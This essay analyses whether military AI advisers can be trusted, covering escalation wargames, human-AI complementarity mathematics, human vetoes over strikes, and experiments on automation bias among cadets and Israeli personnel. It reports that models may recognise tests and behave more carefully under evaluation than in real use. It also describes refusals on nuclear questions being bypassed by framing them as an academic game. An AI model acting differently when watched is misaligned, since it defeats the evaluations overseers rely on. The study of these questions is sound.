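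These numbers are easy to misread. An action counts as matching if the difference between humans and model was not statistically significant, and with 48 human teams a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The designers also built the game so that no action was best, so a mismatch is not an error. All three models were more inclined than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon, which means some mismatches were on the cautious side. The researchers had told the models to imitate human players, so a model that gave wiser advice than the experts would have matched them less closely.

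But the imitation had limits. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the models chose, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony". A commander who asks an AI to play dissenting members of her staff should therefore check that it dissents.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other. In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and designed for battlefield use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

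The game's rules help to explain this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have not faced those payoffs, and the study had no human players for comparison. The models were also playing the roles of leaders. The instructions described two of these leaders in some detail, one of them as prone to dramatic gestures. A model that acts recklessly in such a role might still give sober advice to a real leader. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases a rule that simulated accidents had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it chose.

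Payne's comparison of games with and without a deadline is more useful for judging advisers. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not fully explain the change, and 21 games is a small sample. Still, an army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it was a cautious adviser.

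Results also vary so much between models that comparing officers with AI in general is often too broad. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes another study that tested seven models on 400 international scenarios. A small version of Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when playing the United States.

Even one model's average can hide large differences between its results. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), an agent built on a language model played a computer wargame against demonstration opponents. In one scenario, the agent won every game against the blue opponent and none against the red one, for an average win rate of 50 percent.

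### From the test to the war

Real war is less orderly than any of these tests. *WARBENCH* (2026) draws 136 tactical scenarios from conflicts since the Second World War, partly to address this. It warns that a model that is highly accurate on a remote server with perfect information may fail badly on the smaller computers that troops can carry, and its results show that such constraints severely damage tactical decisions. Tests of an adviser's large version may therefore not show how well the small version issued to troops will perform.

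Unlike snow, an enemy can deliberately mislead the adviser. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if AI becomes good at predicting the solution to a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem. The adviser's accuracy could therefore drop because it had been high enough to worry the enemy. For example, once launcher crews suspect that software recognises their vehicles by shape, they can build a false crane arm out of pipe and canvas, or leave plywood launchers in the open. A test on last year's images can't measure how well the adviser copes with this, because last year's crews were hiding from human observers.

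Comparing an AI with an officer can fail to reveal errors from out-of-date maps, which probably caused the strike on the school in Minab. If both rely on the same old map, both may recommend striking a school. The AI then passes the Arkin test, because it did no worse than a human in similar circumstances. To catch the error, testers would have to check both recommendations against what is actually at the site.

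AI advisers may also give different answers to practically the same question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on its final move against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so a launch was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. The rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English, and was 37 percent when the added instruction was to reason in Japanese.

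People's answers depend on wording too, but an officer whose view of a nuclear strike changed this much because he was asked to think in English would soon lose his post. Consistency is not enough either. Five of the nine models were fairly consistent, recommending a launch in most runs in every version and every language, but those recommendations were appalling on any ordinary view of what is at stake.

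Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore show how the models act when told they are playing a game, which a commander in a real crisis would not tell them. Models may also recognise a test without being told. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish test transcripts from real use. A model that is more careful when its input looks like a test could pass every test and still behave worse in a headquarters.

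One way to reduce this risk is to run the adviser alongside a working staff, on the same live information, and record what it would have recommended without showing anyone. Nothing in the input would then mark it as a test, and the human baseline would be the officers doing the job. The evidence would come in slowly, though, and it would be incomplete. If the staff decides against striking a vehicle that the AI would have recommended striking, often nobody learns what the vehicle was.

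## When should an operator follow an AI that performs about as well as a person?

Suppose an army has tested its AI adviser and its analysts and has a decent record of how well each performs. An analyst must still decide what the vehicle by the road is. The AI labels it a launcher, she thinks it is a crane, and she knows that the AI has been right slightly more often than she has. Whether she should defer to the AI also depends on how often the two of them make the same mistakes, how common launchers are on that road, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The figures in the worked examples are illustrative and do not describe any real system or unit.

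### When the AI and the analyst disagree

On a yes/no question such as "is this a launcher?", a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the share of vehicles the AI gets right and *h* the share the analyst gets right. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Then the AI is right and the analyst wrong in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of all cases, and the reverse happens in a share *h*(1 − *a*). When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

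*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

Suppose an analyst and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If the AI is right 88 percent of the time and the analyst 85 percent, the chance that the AI is right in this disagreement is about 56 percent, not much better than a coin toss. If the AI is right 97 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 85 percent, and the analyst would need a good reason to stick to her own view.

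When the operator and the AI are nearly equal, their disagreement is more useful as a warning than as a guide to which of them is right. Out of 100 vehicles, they would disagree about roughly 23, and she would be wrong about at least 10 of those whether she followed the AI or her own judgement. They would agree about the other 77 and be wrong about only 2. Another image or a colleague's opinion would help far more with the vehicles they disagree about, so she should use her few spare minutes on those.

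The formula assumes that she made up her mind before she saw the AI's label. If she saw the yellow outline first, her opinion already partly reflects the AI's. The two accuracy rates also have to apply to vehicles like this one. If snow cuts the AI's accuracy to 60 percent and leaves hers at 85 percent, the AI will be right in only about 21 percent of their disagreements.

### When they agree

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because the analyst and the AI may be looking at the same image, in which trees hide the back of the vehicle. Suppose their accuracy rates stay at 85 and 88 percent, but both are wrong in 9 percent of cases.

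| Per 100 vehicles (illustrative) | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74.8 | 82 |
| Only the AI right | 13.2 | 6 |
| Only the analyst right | 10.2 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 1.8 | 9 |

If the operator's errors and the AI's are independent, they are right about 98 percent of the time when they agree. If they share errors, that falls to about 90 percent, so an agreed answer is about four times as likely to be wrong. The operator can't tell which case she is in, because agreement looks the same to her in both. Shared errors also make the two agree more often, which probably makes her more confident.

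Shared errors also make a disagreement stronger evidence that the AI is right. The two now disagree about only 9 vehicles in 100, and the AI is right about 6 of them, or 67 percent. But always following the AI still gives her only three more correct answers per 100 vehicles than always keeping her own answer, because their accuracy rates differ by three percentage points.

How often people and language models make the same mistakes seems to vary a lot by task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 0.96 figure probably overstates how alike the forecasters are. If two forecasters both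 give a surprising event a 10 percent chance and it happens, their errors match because the event was hard to foresee, even if they reasoned differently. But a commander who asks for a second forecast still gets little protection against surprise, whether or not the forecasters reason alike.

Byun and Wilder also tried telling the model to argue against the consensus or to look for what people had missed. Some of these instructions reduced the correlation between its errors and people's, but the correlation turned negative in only one of the dozen combinations of instruction and task. A negative correlation would be valuable because the AI would tend to be right where people go wrong. Byun and Wilder prove that a person could then find a cautious way of using the AI that is sure to improve on her own judgement on average, even if she knows only that the AI is better than useless. When errors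 are positively correlated, she has that guarantee only if the AI is good enough, and her own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the correlation.

A second AI is a weaker check on the first than it may seem, because language models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By a rough calculation, averaging the three models' forecasts is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones, if their errors are about equally large. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on the same wrong answer. An analyst who doubts an AI's label on an image would learn more from a radio intercept than from another model's reading of the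 same image.

### How common are launchers?

Suppose 10 percent of the vehicles the AI examines are launchers, and it correctly labels 90 percent of launchers and 90 percent of other vehicles. Out of 1,000 vehicles, it correctly labels 90 of the 100 launchers but also mislabels 90 of the 900 other vehicles as launchers. Half of its "launcher" labels are therefore wrong, although it is right about 900 of the 1,000 vehicles.

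The share of candidates that are targets is called the *base rate*, and it can make good test results misleading. If testers use a set of images in which half the vehicles are launchers, 90 percent of the same software's "launcher" labels will be correct. When a unit points the software at a road full of trucks, only 50 percent of those labels will be correct, even though the software hasn't changed. An AI that gives probabilities has the same problem if the army calibrated it on one mix of vehicles and uses it on another.

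The base rate also matters when the AI and the analyst disagree, because the 56 percent figure averages two kinds of disagreement. Suppose again that the AI is right 88 percent of the time and the analyst 85 percent, that their errors are independent, and that 10 percent of the objects are launchers. If the AI labels an object a launcher and she labels it a crane, the chance that it is a launcher is about 13 percent. If the labels are reversed, the chance is about 8 percent. Both figures are close to the original 10 percent because two opinions of nearly equal accuracy almost cancel out. Even if the AI is right 97 percent of the time, the chance of a launcher is only about 39 percent when the AI labels the object a launcher and she labels it a crane.

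Agreement on a launcher is also weaker evidence than it looked. When the operator and the AI both say launcher, they are right 82 percent of the time if their errors are independent. With the shared errors from the table, they are right only about half the time, because they both give that label to 82 real launchers and 81 other vehicles.

An operator rarely knows the base rate exactly, and it depends on what brought the vehicle to her attention. If an intercepted message mentioned a launcher on this road, the base rate may be far above 10 percent. But she then has to avoid counting the message twice, once in the base rate and again when the AI cites it as a reason for the label.

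### How sure is sure enough?

The threshold for acting that came up in the comparison of prediction and judgement can also be written in terms of two mistakes. Let C₁ be the cost of a wrongful strike, C₂ the cost of wrongly holding fire, and *p* the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C₁, because it is a mistake only if the vehicle is something else. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p*C₂. Striking is the less costly choice when (1 − *p*)C₁ is smaller than *p*C₂, which means when

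*p* > C₁/(C₁ + C₂).

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the threshold is 90 percent.

At a threshold of nine to one, or 90 percent, one good adviser isn't enough when targets are rare. With a 10 percent base rate, a "launcher" label from a source that is right 90 percent of the time raises the probability to 50 percent. The same label from a second, equally accurate and independent source raises it to 90 percent, which just meets the threshold. But if the two sources are wrong together in 5 percent of cases, the probability is only about 65 percent. An operator who overlooked these shared errors would wrongly think she had reached the threshold.

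Byun and Wilder use the same rule for a scientist, who should run an experiment if its chance of success exceeds its cost. The scientist can read most of the cost off a budget. For the launcher, the ratio is a moral judgement that an accuracy score cannot provide, so two commanders could see the same 70 percent and disagree about whether to strike. The law limits the choice, since a commander may not give civilian deaths no weight, but it does not specify the ratio either.

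The ratio also depends on the situation. Holding fire is much more dangerous when the crew is raising its missile to fire than when it is asleep under the trees. Holding fire also often means waiting ten minutes for another image, and the only risk is that the launcher fires or drives away in the meantime. When that risk is small, an operator whose confidence is well short of 90 percent can easily decide to wait, and the decision depends little on whose opinion to follow.

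### Do teams beat their better member?

An analyst who sides with the AI in every disagreement will be exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, she has to tell which disagreements the AI is wrong about. Researchers call it *complementarity* when a human-machine team does better than either the person or the machine alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on how often this happens. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 *effect sizes*, or measured differences in performance. To compare tasks as different as classifying images and writing code, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.5 means that one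 group did better, on average, by half that spread.

Human-AI teams did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). If accuracy were all that mattered, the average experimenter should have used only the better of the two.

The average conceals a large split. When people alone outperformed the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI to it (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment:

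| Share correct | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion and when to trust the AI. Someone who identifies fake reviews about as well as a coin toss has little basis for deciding who is right when the AI disagrees with her. The hypothesis fits the data, but we can infer little from it about an adviser whose overall accuracy is close to the analyst's. In that case, the result lies somewhere between the gains and the losses, and it probably depends on whether the analyst and the AI are good at identifying the same vehicles.

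Most of the AI systems in those experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result is less certain because only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI working alone. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

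*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found an exception to this pattern in the review of requests for court judgments against defendants who never responded. The AI beat unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement. Judging by the earlier experiments, adding a human should have made the results worse, but for most requirements the team did better than the AI. Reviewers caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations. This is probably because a reviewer can open the file and see whether a document is there, which doesn't require her to be better than the AI overall. An analyst can similarly check an AI's reading of an image by zooming in, but she can't check a forecast of enemy intentions this way.

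### Why good advice gets lost

A large experiment with two language models shows in more detail what happens when a person overrules an AI. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, reanalysed data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone, then saw an AI's response and gave a final answer. The workers got 61 percent right alone and 85.1 percent right with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o alone got 88.4 percent. With a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the workers got 79.5 percent right and the model alone got 78.7 percent, which is too close to tell which did better.

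When workers and GPT-4o disagreed, the workers followed the model 70 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that weighed each worker's stated confidence against the model's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92 percent of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7 percent. When the adviser was Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the real workers, apparently because workers could read the weaker model's reasoning and see where it went wrong. The rule also used a record that no analyst has for a new vehicle, because the researchers had run each model on each question many times and knew how often it was right.

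The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar tendency among participants who saw an AI's probability while judging whether statements were true or false. They gave roughly the right weight to the AI's information but far too much to their own, and this overconfidence explained almost all of the tendency. If analysts behave the same way, showing them their own error rate may help more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

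But giving the AI more weight does not always help. Kong and colleagues' model includes a second mistake, *correlation neglect*, which means treating the AI's evidence as new when the person already has much of it. Suppose an analyst is right 85 percent of the time on her own, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and she already has nine-tenths of the AI's evidence. If she counts all of it as new, their formulas put her accuracy slightly below 85 percent. If she also distrusts the AI and gives it half the weight, her distrust offsets the double counting and the AI helps her slightly. Both effects are under half a percentage point, and the overlap between the online workers' evidence and the AI's was low (7 percent for GPT-4o). The overlap is probably much higher when an analyst and an AI study the same satellite image.

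It is hard to judge from results alone whether an operator relies on an AI well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that a team's accuracy can rise because people accept more correct advice or because they have become better at telling correct advice from incorrect. An operator who accepts everything from an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time will also be right 95 percent of the time. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to count separately how often operators accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. The same paper cites an experiment in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the main AI whether or not that AI was right, so a drop in reliance isn't a sign of better judgement either.

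People may do better if they find out how their decisions turn out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Teams tended to outperform the better of the person and the AI working alone when participants received both the AI's explanations and the right answers (*g* = 0.30), but tended to do worse when they received explanations alone (*g* = −0.31). The first estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Still, people can evaluate an explanation more easily if they have seen how often similar ones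 were wrong. Analysts often never learn what a vehicle they assessed really was, which suggests that laboratory results with feedback overstate how well teams would perform in a headquarters.

### Giving the AI some cases and people the others

If people and AI combine their opinions badly, it may be better to divide the cases between them, which researchers call *selective deferral*. The idea goes back at least to a study of radiologists by Agarwal and other economists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). In that study, unless radiologists could learn to weigh an AI's predictions properly, the best arrangement was to assign cases to either a human or the AI, but rarely to a human assisted by AI.

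In the later fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide wherever it was confident and give people the uncertain cases. This did better than full automation or leaving everything to people. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, since they learn little from a probability near 50 percent. But when people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's full assessment helped them considerably. A simple three-level signal (likely false, uncertain, likely true) worked about as well as exact probabilities.

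The experiment used GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The best policy still gave people some of the cases, though a smaller share, but it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case. Fact-checking is easier for a language model than finding launchers under trees, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that the human contribution to accuracy can shrink quickly as models improve.

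The best division of work between people and an AI also depends on how reliable the people are. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) studied a stylised task in which an algorithm handled patients and could pass some to humans. It found that passing some patients to humans worked better than using the algorithm alone. When the humans were reliable enough, passing them all 20 patients worked best.

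An army that requires a person to approve each strike cannot let the AI decide the cases it labels "launcher" with high confidence. Letting the AI decide the cases it labels "not a launcher" with high confidence is easier, and may happen without anyone planning it, because a busy analyst may never look at the vehicles the software does not outline.

Another option is to let AI decide how much human attention each case gets, as in breast cancer screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women that used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas. Compared with the usual two readers, this approach found 29 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Over the next two years, 82 women in the AI group developed a cancer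 between screenings, against 93 in the other group. That gap could easily be due to chance, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes the result only as noninferior, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin.

Every mammogram in the trial still had at least one human reader. A targeting cell could do something similar by having two analysts look at the vehicles most likely to be struck. The hospitals had an advantage, though, because they could follow the women for two years and find out which cancers the readers had missed.

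### Does a human veto make the outcome worse?

If the AI is clearly better than the analyst, there is a serious objection to letting her overrule it. In the online experiment, workers overrode GPT-4o in 30 percent of disagreements, whereas the simulated rule would have done so in about 8 percent, and the extra overrides led to fewer correct answers. In a war, some of those errors would let a missile hit a barracks or a town because somebody refused to believe a correct warning. On this view, the veto reassures commanders while endangering the people it is supposed to protect.

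The objection is serious, but accuracy figures alone don't establish it for strikes. A worker who overrides the AI replaces its answer with another, whereas an analyst with a veto can only prevent a strike, so the veto reduces wrongful strikes but increases missed launchers. We can work out whether this is a good trade when the AI is right 97 percent of the time, the analyst is right 85 percent of the time, and 10 percent of the vehicles are launchers. "AI alone" means striking every vehicle the AI labels a launcher. With the veto, a strike goes ahead only if the analyst agrees. The last column assumes that the AI and the analyst are both wrong in 2 percent of cases.

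| Per 1,000 vehicles (illustrative) | AI alone | Veto, independent errors | Veto, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes | 27 | 4 | 18 |
| Launchers missed | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Total errors | 30 | 22 | 34 |
| Cost if a wrongful strike is nine times as bad | 246 | 54 | 178 |

If the analyst's errors are independent of the AI's, the veto reduces the total number of errors, even though the analyst is much less accurate. Most of the vehicles are not launchers, so the AI raises many false alarms that the analyst can catch. If the analyst and the AI share errors, the veto increases the total, and the objection is right when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. When a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, the veto reduces the total harm in both cases.

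If a mistaken strike counts nine times as much as a missed launcher, never striking would give a weighted error total of 100, because it would miss 100 launchers and hit nobody by mistake. That is better than following the AI alone or giving the analyst a veto when their errors are shared. In this example, only 78 percent of the AI's "launcher" labels are correct, and 82 percent of those the analyst agrees with if their errors are shared. Both are below the 90 percent threshold. Neither trusting the AI nor giving the analyst a veto makes up for the missing evidence, so the team needs another source of evidence before anyone strikes.

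The case against the veto also depends on how people use it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a person who weighed her own evidence and the AI's correctly would never do worse on average than the AI alone. But no simple rule can replace this skill in every situation. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that if two advisers give calibrated probabilities, any fixed rule for combining them will in some circumstances do worse than the less accurate adviser, unless it almost always defers to the same one. Such a rule may still work well in practice. Peng and colleagues also note that a team is guaranteed to avoid this problem if one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

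The analyst will often recognise an obvious error from information the AI did not have. For example, a construction firm might phone to say that its crane has broken down on that road. If such a call is twenty times as likely when the vehicle is a crane as when it is a launcher, it lowers the chance of a launcher from the 78 percent supported by the AI's label to about 15 percent. She should then veto the strike, even though the AI is right far more often than she is. Her reason for overruling the AI is much weaker if she has only a feeling about the vehicle's shape, formed from the same image the AI used, though the threshold may still require her to wait.

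## Do military personnel trust AI advice too much or too little?

A human veto helps only if the person who holds it tends to accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Both kinds of mistake have killed people. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them to an error in an automated aid, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

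Accidents can't show whether over-trust or under-trust is more common, because nobody investigates the thousands of cases in which a crew relied on a machine and nothing went wrong. Researchers have therefore started running experiments on cadets and serving personnel. One found that cadets were misled less often than civilians, another found that soldiers trusted AI less than human analysts, and a third found no reaction to the AI. This evidence doesn't establish that soldiers in general over-trust or under-trust AI.

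### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

The largest experiment used civilians. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned three identifying features (wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape) and practised on five aircraft, with immediate feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden.

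After most of their answers, participants received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right.

People changed their answers after 23 percent of the advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. In their view, people who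 know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a high rate of changes doesn't necessarily mean that people trusted the AI too much. Few people had a strong background in AI (only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly), so the right-hand end of the curve depends on a small group. The paper's appendix has some better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted decisions that turned out right rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

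The average participant was also bad at the task, getting about 53 percent of the practice aircraft right when tossing a coin would have got 50 percent. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by taking advice, even if it is worthless, and these participants were sometimes told that their adviser had been extensively tested. Following its advice is hard to call over-trust in any sense that would worry an army. It would be more useful to know how people treat advice when they can do the task themselves.

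### Are cadets harder to mislead?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The measure of automation bias came from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

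These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are calculated from all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. In both comparisons, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public. But the rates for rounds with wrong advice are more useful to an officer who wants to know how often a wrong answer from the AI will fool her staff.

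Even those rates include rounds in which wrong advice could do no damage. There were only two possible answers, so a participant whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and had no correct answer to abandon. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for the public), wrong advice would have overturned about 11 percent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 percent of the public's. These estimates are rough because the real rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not.

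The gap may also have little to do with attitudes to AI. The practice scores show that the cadets could tell the aircraft apart and most of the public largely couldn't, so the cadets had better reasons to stick to their answers. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, and the scores did not predict who was misled, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, since someone who guesses every time will get at least four right about 19 percent of the time.

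The three years between the surveys are another problem. In that time, ChatGPT brought AI chatbots to a mass audience, and many people learned from experience that a fluent AI can be wrong. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they concede that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI is partly due to the later date. Civilian students surveyed in 2025 would have been a much better comparison group. The cadets were also all American, while the public sample came from nine countries, and more of the cadets were men (72 percent against 43 percent).

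It is fairly likely that these cadets were harder to mislead than the young civilians, but much less clear that military training was the reason. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may have helped, but say their study cannot establish the cause.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent), but whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. Young members of the public hardly reacted to either piece of information. The cadets' response is roughly what one would want from officers, who should care more about whether a system works than about what it is made of. But the cadets were relying on a description, and the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers had set the accuracy of both at random. A cadet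 had almost no chance of finding this out in ten rounds.

### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report high rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. They conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept incorrect advice, which would make under-trust much the bigger problem. However, these rates probably include many rounds in which nobody rejected any advice.

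Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice. That makes about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the reported denominator of 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560, compared with a reported 1,592. The denominators therefore seem to include all the easier AI rounds, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant.

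The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected correct advice in 229 of those 258 rounds. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, the AI's advice matched a correct first answer in about 199 of the 258, and a cadet who keeps an answer that the AI agrees with has not shown aversion to algorithms.

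On this estimate, the cadets rejected correct advice about 30 of the roughly 59 times it contradicted them. That would still be a lot, but small changes in the assumptions would move the estimate considerably, and it shouldn't be used to compare the cadets with the public. The 30 rejections also wouldn't all be cases of distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish people who distrust the AI from people who are confident in their own first answer.

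### Approving a strike

The best evidence of under-trust comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky report two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They closely replicated the interface and functions of an AI system used in targeting, and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

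Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader commenting on Schneier's post says the more detailed version gave three pieces of source data for each strike.

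This study tested a large sample of military personnel on something close to the real task, so it deserves more weight than a survey of civilians. Shereshevsky reasonably argues that legal and ethical writers have assumed automation bias in targeting without evidence. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Whether this was aversion or sound judgement depends on how reliable the AI was compared with the intelligence officers.

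The stronger effect at high collateral damage may not mean that people trust the AI less when more lives are at stake. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 92 percent likely to be valid if a human analyst reports it and 85 percent likely if the AI does. For a strike in an empty field, she might require a probability of 50 percent, so she approves both. For a strike beside an apartment block, she might require 90 percent, and then she approves only the analyst's. Her opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but a small difference in trust has become the difference between a strike and no strike. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.)

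The result also concerns trust in AI relative to trust in people, so it doesn't show whether either gets enough scrutiny. An officer who approves 95 percent of the targets suggested by analysts and 90 percent of those suggested by AI prefers the human advice, but she might still be approving far too many of both. This is one reason the experiment doesn't contradict reports from operations. *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare* (Serhan, 2024), for example, describes Israeli officers who said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggest bombing targets. A second reason is that people in an experiment on AI and targeting may be more careful than they would be at work.

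It is encouraging that the gap disappeared, but there are two possible readings. Participants who saw more of the underlying information may have judged the target on the evidence, regardless of who had supplied it. Or the extra detail may have made the AI look more credible. The abstract supports the first reading, since it reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. A study could test this by giving participants detailed but mistaken recommendations and counting how many they caught.

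### Shoot or hold fire?

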